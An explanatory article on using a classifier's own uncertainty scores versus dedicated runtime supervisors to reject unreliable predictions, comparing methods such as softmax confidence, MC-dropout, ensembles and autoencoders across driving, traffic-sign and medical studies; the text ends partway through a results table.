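# Using a model's own uncertainty to decide which predictions to accept

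## What it means for a model's uncertainty to supervise the model

A traffic-sign classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a camera image of a road sign and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". It returns a label for every image, even when mud covers most of the sign, and the car's other software receives that label in the same form as the label of a clean sign. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) recreated such conditions by adding nine kinds of defect to photographs of German road signs, including rain, haze, dirt on the sign and dirt on the lens. The failure they consider is a wrong label, such as "stop" for a speed-limit sign.

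Weiss and Tonella (2021) point out in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* that a neural network computes a prediction for any input, whereas a person who cannot read a sign may answer "I do not know". Better training makes wrong predictions rarer, but no training set covers every combination of weather, light and unusual events that a self-driving car can encounter. Weiss and Tonella cite one that crashed into an overturned truck, probably because its training data contained too few overturned trucks. Anyone who builds a system around a neural network has to assume that some predictions will be wrong and plan for them.

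### Model, check and fallback

One way to plan for wrong predictions is a design pattern with three parts: a model, a supervisor and a fallback. The model makes a prediction, and the supervisor decides, while the system runs, whether the prediction may be used. If the supervisor rejects the prediction, the system ignores it and runs the fallback.

The fallback depends on how much time there is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a car that switches on its warning lights and slowly stops, a diagnostic system that hands a medical image to a doctor, and a customer service that asks the user for more information and tries again. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) adds the option of passing the case to a more powerful model. For cars, *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and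 colleagues, 2019) proposes a "safe track" of simpler control software without machine learning, so that engineers can certify it by conventional methods.

Since before neural networks, safety engineers have built components that monitor another component and step in when it goes wrong, under names such as "checker" and "safety bag". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such components, criticizes machine learning research for concentrating on detecting bad predictions and neglecting recovery. The criticism is fair, because correctly rejecting a prediction protects nobody if the fallback is unsafe, as an abrupt stop on a motorway would be.

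### The acceptance rule

The check can be a comparison of two numbers. Write *u(i)* for the uncertainty score of the model's prediction on input *i*: one number per prediction, meant to be higher the likelier the prediction is to be wrong. Write *t* for the cut-off, which the builder fixes in advance. Weiss and Tonella's rule is then:

**Accept the prediction on input *i* if and only if *u(i)* < *t*.**

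If *u(i)* is at least *t*, the system uses the fallback. Many papers equivalently use confidence, the reverse of uncertainty, and accept a prediction when its confidence is high enough.

Groß and colleagues define uncertainty as the probability of a specific failure, so a score of 0.02 should mean two wrong labels in a hundred such cases. This property is useful, but the rule only needs the scores to be in the right order, with wrong predictions scoring higher than right ones. If a builder squares every (positive) score and the cut-off, each prediction stays on the same side of the cut-off, and every decision stays the same.

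Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which gives each class a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest number, and one minus that number is the simplest uncertainty score.

Softmax numbers are often far too high to be read as probabilities, but their order can still be useful. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. The softmax number for the digit it chose averaged 91%, so a builder who rejected only predictions under 50% would accept most of the noise. But when one real digit and one noise image were picked at random, the real digit had the larger softmax number about 90% of the time.

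The same holds for ordinary mistakes. When the classifier misread a digit, it assigned its wrong answer an average probability of 86%, but a correct prediction scored higher than an incorrect one in about 97% of random pairs. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection of small photographs in 100 classes, that share was 87%. A score can therefore be useless as a probability but good enough to supervise with, provided the builder chooses *t* from the scores on a validation set (labelled examples not used in training) and doesn't treat the score as a probability.

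### False alarms and missed errors

Supervision is itself a yes-or-no classification, in which the supervisor accepts or rejects each prediction. It can make two kinds of mistake. A **false alarm** is a correct prediction that the supervisor rejects, and a **missed error** is a wrong prediction that it accepts.

Weiss and Tonella treat wrong predictions, which the supervisor is meant to detect, as the "positive" class, so in their paper a false alarm is a false positive and a missed error is a false negative. Hendrycks and Gimpel report some results with correct predictions as the positive class and others with wrong ones, so a reader comparing published rates needs to know which class is positive.

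Raising *t* makes the supervisor accept more predictions, so false alarms fall and missed errors rise. Lowering *t* does the opposite. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 images, getting 950 right and 50 wrong, and the builder tries three values of *t*.

| Cut-off *t* | False alarms | Missed errors | Acceptance rate | Supervised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 5 | 76.5% | 99.3% |
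| 0.20 | 95 | 12 | 86.7% | 98.6% |
| 0.50 | 19 | 30 | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| No supervisor | 0 | 50 | 100% | 95.0% |

The acceptance rate is the share of all inputs whose predictions the supervisor accepts. Supervised accuracy is accuracy over the accepted predictions only. In the second row, the supervisor accepts 855 right predictions and 12 wrong ones, so supervised accuracy is 855/867, or 98.6%. Weiss and Tonella argue for leaving out rejected predictions because the system never uses them, so it doesn't matter whether they were right. They also insist on reporting the two figures together, because a supervisor can often reach high accuracy by rejecting nearly everything, and a system with no supervisor already has an acceptance rate of 100%. In their experiments on MNIST, even simple softmax scores raised accuracy from 97% to almost 100% while the system still accepted about 88% of the digits.

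In practice, the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions overlap, sometimes badly, so no value of *t* separates them perfectly. Henriksson and colleagues took a classifier with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and mixed in an equal number of pictures from another collection, counting every prediction on those as an error. As they tightened the cut-off, the error rate among accepted predictions fell steadily but never reached zero. Some of the wrong predictions had the lowest uncertainty scores of all, so no value of *t* could exclude them without rejecting everything. Tightening the cut-off accepts fewer wrong predictions but rejects more right ones, and reducing both kinds of mistake takes a better score or a better model.

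A missed error and a false alarm are rarely equally serious. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) note in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that in a self-driving car, a missed error may end in a fatal crash, whereas a false alarm mostly annoys the driver.

Errors are also harder to define in driving than in sign recognition, because a steering angle has no single correct value and a small deviation on a straight road may do no harm. Researchers have to decide what counts as wrong before they can count false alarms and missed errors. Weiss and Tonella suggest either setting a tolerable deviation or counting only the inputs that lead the whole system to fail. Stocco and colleagues take the second approach and look for collisions and cars leaving the road, which usually follow several poor steering angles in a row.

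### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

A prediction can be unreliable because of the input or because of the model's training, and Weiss and Tonella illustrate the difference with handwritten digits. One of their images could be either a 1 or a 4, so even an ideal model would sometimes get it wrong. The uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input like this is called *aleatoric*.

Another image shows a 4 written as a Roman numeral. Anyone who knows Roman numerals can read it, but a model trained only on ordinary digits has no basis for classifying it. Papers call such an unfamiliar input "out of distribution" and the resulting uncertainty *epistemic*. The difference can also be harder to see. A slight disturbance in the background of an ordinary digit can mislead a model whose training data contained nothing similar.

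The two problems have different remedies. More and better training data can make the Roman numeral familiar, but only a more informative input can settle whether the other writer meant a 1 or a 4. The muddy traffic sign may have both problems, if the mud hides the number and the training data included no muddy signs. Unlike the digit reader, the car gets another picture a moment later. Groß and colleagues improved accuracy by combining the labels from successive images of the same sign as the car approached.

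*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input *x* as ambiguous if and only if *P(c | x)* > 0 for more than one class *c*, where *P(c | x)* is the true probability that *x* belongs to *c*. The definition does not refer to any model, so a classifier's uncertainty about an image does not make the image ambiguous. The paper also distinguishes ambiguous inputs from invalid ones, which belong to no class.

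In their medical example, a system looks for cancer in ultrasound images, and the right response depends on why it is uncertain. If an image shows a kind of implant that was rare in training, a human expert can label it, and the labelled image can be used in the next round of training. If the image is of a familiar kind but contains too little information, an expert may do no better, and the system should give a probability that helps the patient decide about further tests. If the picture is not an ultrasound image at all, the system should reject it and raise an alert.

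A single uncertainty score does not show which of these cases has occurred. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier's softmax numbers were most evenly spread over the ten digits, and searched them by hand for ambiguity. They picked out 18 candidates, of which only a few were clearly ambiguous. The rest included invalid images and legible digits that the model was still uncertain about. The acceptance rule works whatever the reason for a high score, but a fallback that depends on the reason needs information beyond the score.

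### Other names for the same rule

The rule has been in the literature for more than half a century under several names. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. A *reject option* lets a model return no prediction. Chow showed that, for a given penalty for abstaining, a classifier should use this option whenever its confidence falls below a certain threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) treats "selective prediction", "classification with a reject option" and "abstention" as names for the same idea, as does Rabanser.

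Papers on selective prediction usually write the model as *f* and add a selection function *s* that outputs 1 to accept a prediction and 0 to reject it. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), the combined system returns *f(x)* when *s(x)* = 1 and ⊥, meaning abstention, when *s(x)* = 0. The acceptance rule sets *s(x)* = 1 exactly when the uncertainty *u(x)* is below the threshold *t*. These papers call the acceptance rate "coverage" and the average loss over accepted inputs "risk". If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, risk is one minus supervised accuracy.

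Terminology varies slightly. Ferreira and colleagues reserve "selective classification" for models that learn to predict and to reject in a single training run, while *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies the term to an already trained network. Software engineers also use the terms "monitoring", "input validation" and "misbehaviour prediction".

### Dedicated supervisors

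The model's own uncertainty is only one possible basis for the check. A dedicated supervisor is a separate component that someone builds or trains for the purpose, and three kinds recur in the literature:

- **Autoencoders** are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it; Stocco and colleagues train them on normal driving images and take a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.
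- **Surprise adequacy**, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measures how far a network's internal activations for an input lie from those seen in training.
- **Dissector**, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), trains a small classifier on each layer of the network and looks for disagreement between the layers about the final prediction.

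Each of these also produces a number, so the builder still has to choose a cut-off and faces false alarms and missed errors. But the numbers carry different information. An autoencoder that receives only the image gives the same score whether or not the classifier has labelled that image correctly. Ferreira and colleagues warn against confusing whether an input is unfamiliar with whether the prediction is wrong, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. They recommend judging any supervisor by the wrong predictions it catches.

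## What is saved by not building a separate supervisor

A classifier with a softmax layer already produces an uncertainty score with every prediction, so a builder can supervise it by adding one comparison to the code. To use a dedicated supervisor such as an autoencoder, the builder has to design and train it, then run it beside the model. Weiss and Tonella call the model's own uncertainty the most obvious basis for a supervisor and give three reasons for preferring it: researchers have studied the techniques intensively, most need no large extra component, and libraries supply the code for those that need it.

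A builder who uses the model's own uncertainty still has to compare techniques on the system's own data, because extensive research has not found one that is always best. MC-dropout, which runs the same model many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary, collected more than 2,300 citations in its first four years. Weiss and Tonella compared the main techniques on four image collections and found none that was best on every collection and at every cut-off. Ferreira and colleagues report that studies use different evaluation methods and reach conflicting results.

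The second reason is strongest for softmax scores, and for MC-dropout if the model already has dropout layers. It is weaker for deep ensembles, which combine several copies of a model trained from different random starting points and use their disagreement as the score. The builder has to train and store every copy, which may take more computing than training one autoencoder. But the ensemble may also predict better than a single model. On CIFAR-10, Weiss and Tonella's ensemble of 50 networks labelled 86% of the test images correctly, against 82% for a single network, although it brought no improvement on MNIST.

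Weiss and Tonella wrote a library, uncertainty-wizard, that lets a developer switch techniques by changing a few lines of code. Some techniques are still difficult to use, even with ready-made code. Weiss and Tonella also tried Flipout, which replaces a network's fixed weights with probability distributions, by swapping the network's ordinary layers for Flipout layers. Their first Flipout models for traffic signs reached an accuracy of only 6%. Even the Flipout models that trained successfully did worse than the other networks on every dataset where Weiss and Tonella tried them.

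### The work added to each prediction

*Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) compares how much computation different supervisors need. The softmax score needs the least, because the supervisor only reads one number from a list that the classifier has already computed. An autoencoder needs one pass through a second network, which can run at the same time as the model. MC-dropout and ensembles multiply the model's own computation. In Weiss and Tonella's earlier experiments, about 20 passes were enough for most scores. Parallel hardware can remove much of the delay, but the system still does about 20 times the computation, which rules these methods out on very small devices.

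The two original variants of surprise adequacy become slow when the training set is large. A later variant uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data relative to the data's usual spread. This variant needs only a stored summary of the training set and is light enough to run on a microcontroller.

| Source of the score | Added work per prediction | What the builder needs besides the model |
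|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax number | Reading one number | Nothing |
| MC-dropout | About 20 passes through the model | Dropout layers that can stay on during use |
| Deep ensemble | One pass through each further copy | Training data, and time to train the copies |
| Autoencoder | One pass through a second network | Training inputs, and time to train the autoencoder |
| Surprise adequacy | A comparison with stored activations or a summary of them | Training data and access to the model's inner layers |

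Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, timed several of these methods on a text classifier that sorts sentences in several languages into simple and complex. The softmax method took 1.60 seconds to score one fifth of the data on a graphics processor, and they point out that this adds no time if the system needs the prediction anyway. The Mahalanobis distance took 5.78 seconds, and 20 passes with dropout took 21.12 seconds. Two standard outlier detectors, which look for unusual sentences among the model's internal representations, took about 1.35 seconds each. A dedicated check can therefore also be fast, and when it is, reusing the model's uncertainty mainly saves development work.

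The score that takes the least work to obtain comes from a softmax layer, which not every model has. A network that steers a car, for example, outputs only an angle, so there is no ready-made score to compare with a cut-off. The builder must then either run the network several times on each input or build a separate supervisor, and it is no longer obvious that the first option saves work.

### Access to the training data

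Several dedicated supervisors need the model's training data. SelfOracle, the autoencoder of Stocco and colleagues, learned from the same images as the car's steering network. Surprise adequacy needs the activations that the training data produced in the model. A company that trained its own model has this data, but one that pays to use a model on someone else's server usually does not. Weiss and Tonella note that even if the provider released the data, it might be too large to process easily.

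A confidence figure returned with the prediction avoids this problem. Weiss and Tonella (2023) give the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI hosted. Users could request the most likely alternatives for each piece of text, with their log-likelihoods, at no additional charge. Some services don't return such figures, which leaves their users without a softmax score.

The advantage doesn't extend to every uncertainty method. An ensemble requires training the model again several times, which takes both the inputs and their labels, whereas an autoencoder needs only the inputs. MC-dropout needs no training data if the model has dropout layers, but the builder must be able to switch them on, and users of a hosted model normally can't.

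### A test on simulated roads

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator, using DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. The uncertainty score was the variance of the angle over repeated predictions, either from one network with dropout or from the members of an ensemble. The two dedicated supervisors were SelfOracle and ThirdEye. ThirdEye derives its score from maps of the image regions that the steering network relies on.

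The test drives contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some drives took place in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others in moderate rain, fog or snow. A third group took place in sunny weather, but the researchers who created the drives had deliberately impaired the steering network, for example by training it inadequately. A supervisor succeeded if it raised an alarm within a given one-second window before the failure. Grewal and colleagues tested windows one, two and three seconds ahead, because earlier work suggested that three seconds is enough to prevent a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour.

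They summarized the results with the F3 score, which combines *recall*, the share of failures that the supervisor predicted, with *precision*, the share of its alarms that were justified:

**F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)**

The formula gives recall much more weight than precision. A supervisor that predicts every failure scores about 87 out of 100 even if more than half of its alarms are false.

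| Supervisor | Extreme weather (F3) | Moderate weather (F3) | Impaired networks (F3) | Average F3 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 17.7 ms |
| MC-dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| MC-dropout, 128 passes | 67 | 65 | 90 | 74 | 46.9 ms |
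| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | about 100 times an ensemble's |

MC-dropout with 64 passes averaged 73, so additional passes did not help. The ensembles' lead over both dedicated supervisors was statistically significant, but MC-dropout's one-point lead over SelfOracle was not. MC-dropout predicted 92% of failures against SelfOracle's 79%, but nearly two thirds of its alarms were false. All methods did worse when they had to warn earlier. With three seconds of warning, the ensemble of 50 fell to 84, the ensemble of 5 to 80 and SelfOracle to 61.

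In extreme weather, SelfOracle beat the small ensembles because it raised fewer false alarms. The ensemble of five predicted every failure and SelfOracle predicted 95% of them, but only 42% of the ensemble's alarms were justified, compared with 72% of SelfOracle's. A builder might reasonably prefer SelfOracle's autoencoder if they expect mainly severe weather and their drivers would soon switch off an oversensitive alarm.

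Dividing the times for ensembles and MC-dropout by the number of passes gives between 0.35 and 0.5 milliseconds per pass for both. The ensemble of five is fast because it needs only five passes and the steering network is tiny, at about 4.7 MB. About 30 such passes would fit in the 12.8 milliseconds SelfOracle takes. With a much larger model, the ensemble could be slower than SelfOracle, because the autoencoder's running time depends on the image and not on the size of the model it supervises.

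MC-dropout used 635 MB of memory and the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB, while ThirdEye used 7.3 GB and SelfOracle 27.6 GB. SelfOracle's figure is probably due to the software tested, not to autoencoders in general. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes an autoencoder with about 560,000 parameters that needs less than 34 MB of graphics memory and takes about 5 milliseconds per door cycle on a small onboard computer. Door signals are simpler than camera images, but SelfOracle used about 800 times as much memory.

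Several choices in the study favoured the uncertainty methods. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at its best-scoring cut-off on the test drives, which no builder could know in advance. They also tried 63 settings of MC-dropout and 30 ensembles and presented the top three of each, but took only one setting of each dedicated supervisor from the earlier papers. The study covers one simulator and one type of steering network, so the ensembles' large lead is a good reason to test them first, but they may not lead by as much elsewhere.

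Grewal and colleagues had to retrain the driving model, DAVE-2, for both uncertainty methods. For MC-dropout, they also added a dropout layer between every two layers of the network, and with a dropout rate above 0.40 the network could no longer complete a lap. SelfOracle, a separate supervisor, works with an existing steering network unchanged, so in this case using the model's own uncertainty required more work on the model.

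The test drives came from earlier research in which the original networks steered the car, and Grewal and colleagues do not report repeating the drives with the retrained networks. If the retrained networks only scored the recorded images, the measured uncertainty was not strictly that of the network that failed. This matters most for the impaired networks, because unimpaired networks would have scored their drives, and a network with the same fault might have been less uncertain.

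### Rejecting an input before the model runs

A supervisor that uses only the input can reject it before the model runs, whereas the model's own uncertainty is available only after at least one full pass. On a battery-powered device, or with a model billed per request, skipping that pass can save more energy or money than the supervisor requires.

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, measured this on a microcontroller of the kind that a wearable heart monitor might use. Their filter is a small network that gives each ten-second heart recording a score for how unusual it is, and the diagnostic classifier runs only if the recording passes. Let *F* be the energy the filter uses per recording, *C* the energy of one pass through the classifier and *r* the share of recordings that the filter rejects. The average energy per recording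 is then:

**F + (1 − r) × C**

A supervisor that needs *K* passes through the classifier uses *K* × *C*, however many recordings it rejects. The filter therefore uses less energy whenever *F*/*C* < *K* − 1 + *r*. With 20 passes, this holds even for a filter that uses 19 times as much energy as the classifier.

In tests with a small classifier, the filter and classifier together used between 1.93 and 6.99 millijoules per recording, ensembles between 8.76 and 17.51, and MC-dropout 52.53. With a larger classifier on the same processor, MC-dropout took at least 41 seconds to assess a recording, although a new one arrived every ten seconds. The gap was smaller on a specialized chip for neural networks, where one MC-dropout configuration used 3.85 millijoules instead of 52.53.

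The filter's main advantage was lower energy use. Ibrahim and colleagues left one group of heart diseases out of the training data at a time and tested which method best recognized it as unfamiliar. Filters did best on two of the four groups and MC-dropout on the other two. As in the driving study, the energy figures are for cut-offs chosen using the test data.

The formula also shows when relying on the model's own uncertainty uses less energy than adding a filter. For a score that needs only one pass, such as the largest softmax value, *K* is 1 and the condition becomes *F*/*C* < *r*. A filter that rejects 10% of recordings then saves energy only if it uses less than a tenth of the energy of a classifier pass. The condition is easier to meet when the score needs repeated passes.

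For hosted models, the potential saving is money. Weiss and Tonella (2023) report that a single long request to a customized GPT-3 model could cost up to $0.48 at the time. They still advise against an input-only supervisor, because it puts a heavy load on the user's device, typically misses ambiguous inputs and may need the provider's training data. Instead, they propose running a small model on the device, accepting its answer when its uncertainty is low, and sending only the remaining inputs to the large model. In all four of their case studies, this halved the number of paid requests with hardly any loss of accuracy.

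### What still has to be built

Using the model's own uncertainty saves the builder from making a separate supervisor, but most of the other work remains. The system still needs a fallback for rejected predictions, and the builder still needs a cut-off and a validation set to choose it with. SelfOracle sets its cut-off using data from ordinary driving, without labelled failures, and Grewal and colleagues used the same method for their uncertainty scores. But measuring how many errors such a cut-off misses requires labelled examples of right and wrong behaviour.

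A supervisor that reuses the model's uncertainty also needs upkeep. Weiss and Tonella advise developers to keep monitoring and adapting the supervisor after release, because no test covers all the conditions a system will meet. Reusing the model's uncertainty even adds a task, since retraining the model can shift all its scores and the builder has to check the cut-off after every update. An autoencoder that uses only the input gives the same scores after the model is retrained, although the errors it has to catch may have changed.

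### The loss of independence

An uncertainty score computed from the model's own weights can fail to flag the model's errors. Suppose many signs of one type were mislabeled in the training data for a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier would learn the wrong label and predict it with high confidence, so its uncertainty score would be low in the cases where the system needs a warning. The members of an ensemble trained on the same labels would probably all make the same mistake.

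Adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to make a model fail, exploit the same weakness. They typically work by changing the values in the output layer, and a softmax supervisor takes its score from that layer. Weiss and Tonella warn that an attacker can therefore easily produce a wrong prediction with high confidence. An autoencoder does not use the classifier's output, so the attacker would have to defeat it separately.

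An independent supervisor also has organizational advantages. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a safety team can develop an external monitor after the model is finished, and that people with different expertise are less likely to repeat the model designers' mistakes. They raise the point about expertise as an objection to models that learn to predict and to reject in a single training run, where any change to the monitor means retraining everything. A softmax score avoids the retraining, but it still comes from the network the model designers built.

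However, Ferreira and colleagues also call independence a "double-edged sword", because a supervisor that doesn't use the model's internals has trouble predicting where that model will fail. Two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct an image well even when the model cannot handle it. SelfOracle's score of 57 on the impaired steering networks fits this explanation, since the sunny road looked normal and the fault was in the network that steered the car.

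Safety standards may require some builders to have a separate supervisor. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, requires independent safety mechanisms that detect a sufficient share of faults. The same paper describes ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, as building on this requirement and addressing unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A carmaker would find it hard to present a steering network's own uncertainty as an independent check on that network, so it may need a separate monitor even if the network's uncertainty catches more errors. It can also combine that uncertainty with other checks. Ferreira and colleagues cite a system for emergency drone landings that used MC-dropout with two other monitors.

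## Which errors the model's own uncertainty catches, and which a dedicated supervisor catches better

A dedicated supervisor is worth its extra work only if it catches errors that the model's own uncertainty misses, and whether it does depends on the kind of error. The largest softmax probability is excellent at flagging images that could belong to two classes, while most dedicated supervisors are useless for these. The best dedicated supervisors are much better than the softmax probability at flagging images that should never have reached the model.

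### Sixteen supervisors and four kinds of difficult input

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors on two collections of small greyscale images: the handwritten digits of MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothes, shoes and bags. Eleven of the supervisors used the model's own uncertainty and five were dedicated. The researchers took four network designs, trained each one five times and averaged the results. Each supervisor had to tell ordinary test images from four kinds of difficult ones:

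- **Ambiguous** images blend two classes, such as a digit that could be a 3 or an 8. Weiss and colleagues generated them with an autoencoder, by picking points between two classes in its compressed representation.
- **Adversarial** images are ordinary ones that four standard attacks altered to fool the classifier.
- **Corrupted** images have realistic damage that leaves the right label unchanged.
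- **Invalid** images come from the other collection, so the digit classifier receives shoes and the fashion classifier receives digits.

The table below reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen difficult image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect supervisor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Each cell lists the MNIST classifiers' figure first, then the Fashion-MNIST classifiers' figure.

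| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax number | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | 0.97 / 0.90 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| Dissector | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| DSA | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| MDSA | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
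| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

DSA and MDSA are both forms of surprise adequacy. MDSA is the variant that uses the Mahalanobis distance, measured here to the training activations of the predicted class. For DSA, let *a* be the training example of the predicted class whose activations are nearest to those of the input *x*, and let *b* be the example of any other class nearest to *a*. Then:

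**DSA(*x*) = distance from *x* to *a* / distance from *a* to *b***

A high value means that the input lies far from its supposed class, relative to the gap between that class and its nearest neighbour.

Dissector is a dedicated supervisor, but its results closely follow those of the softmax score. The small classifiers it adds to the network's layers also respond mainly to competition between classes. Adding a separate supervisor helps little if its score carries the same information as the softmax layer.

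A different score can also make the model's own uncertainty more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. With MC-dropout, Weiss and colleagues tried mutual information, which is high when the repeated passes give different predictions. For the fashion classifiers, using it instead of the plain softmax score raised the result on invalid images from 0.73 to 0.86 but lowered it on ambiguous images from 0.91 to 0.73.

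### Why the supervisors have different blind spots

The class probabilities in a softmax layer sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If an image looks half like a 3 and half like an 8, a well-trained network gives each class about 0.5, whereas for a clear 3 it gives that class nearly all the probability. On the ambiguous digits, the classifiers ranked the intended label first only 53% of the time but in their top two 98% of the time, so the softmax probabilities usually identified the right pair of candidates.

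The classifiers had an advantage here because Weiss and colleagues had put ambiguous images into the training set so that they wouldn't count as unfamiliar. When they trained on ordinary digits only, the average entropy of the softmax scores (how evenly they are spread) on ambiguous digits dropped from 1.22 to 0.73. That is still far above the 0.10 for ordinary digits, but softmax scores will probably work less well than the table suggests when the training data contain few ambiguous examples.

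Because of the same design choice, the network had already been trained on ambiguous images, so activation distances cannot detect ambiguity. This doesn't explain why MDSA scored well below 0.5, meaning it rated the ambiguous image as more familiar in about seven of ten random pairs. One possible reason is that generated images are smoother and more typical than real ones.

Softmax scores are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs because of *feature collapse*. The network maps an unfamiliar input to nearly the same internal activations as a familiar one, so the softmax layer returns the same confident scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is expected. A classifier trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If the dog shares the features that the network uses to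 identify trucks, the network will confidently classify it as a truck.

An activation distance can still help if the collapse is incomplete. The last layer before the output of ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, holds 768 numbers. The softmax score reduces these to one number, the largest softmax output. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that, for any given image, a small change in the 768 numbers affects this score only if it has a component in one particular direction. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training images in the other 767 independent directions, which hardly affect the score, and a distance measure can detect that difference.

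If the collapse is complete, activation distances fail too. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its activations for dogs and cats largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no builder could do in advance. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, so no distance measure would have been enough for those networks.

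An autoencoder avoids feature collapse in the classifier because it works on the image itself, but it can miss invalid inputs that are simpler than its training data. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs a shoe badly, and the large error gives it a perfect detection score. Training on clothing, which has richer textures and shapes, also enables it to reconstruct a plain digit, so its score is 0.49. The builder therefore needs to know whether invalid inputs will be more complex or simpler than the training data.

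Detectors for medical images also recognize some kinds of unusual scans better than others. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests one based on a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable data are under the training distribution. It recognized scans of the wrong organ with an AUROC of 1.00, but scans of reduced resolution with an AUROC of only 0.62. The low-resolution scans may resemble the plain digits, since reducing the resolution removes detail without adding anything unusual.

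Whether a classifier's softmax score exposes an adversarial image depends on the strength of the attack. A minimal attack changes the image just enough to flip the label, so the wrong label gets a low enough score to raise suspicion. A stronger attack can give the wrong label a high score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that, under such attacks, the largest softmax score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.37, because the attacked images usually scored higher than the clean ones. Checking whether the prediction stays the same under six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, reached 0.83. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it, although far fewer attacks then succeed.

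Activation distances also have practical problems. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) found in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that choosing a different layer of the same network can reduce the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82, and that retraining the same network from a different random start can change the scores considerably.

### Benchmarks that count wrong predictions

The comparison of 16 supervisors seems to favour a dedicated supervisor for everything except ambiguity, but two other studies from 2022 reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

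Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue, like Ferreira and colleagues, that supervisors should be tested on whether they catch wrong predictions rather than whether they recognize unusual inputs. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on six image collections, including camera-trap animals, tissue slides and house numbers. The test images included ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unseen subclasses (such as a new breed of a known animal) and entirely new classes.

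None of the tested methods from the literature beat the softmax baseline across this range. The results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 illustrate this. Here AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

| Test images | Largest softmax number | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Unseen subclasses | 0.82 | 0.58 |
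| Corrupted | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 0.90 | 0.95 |

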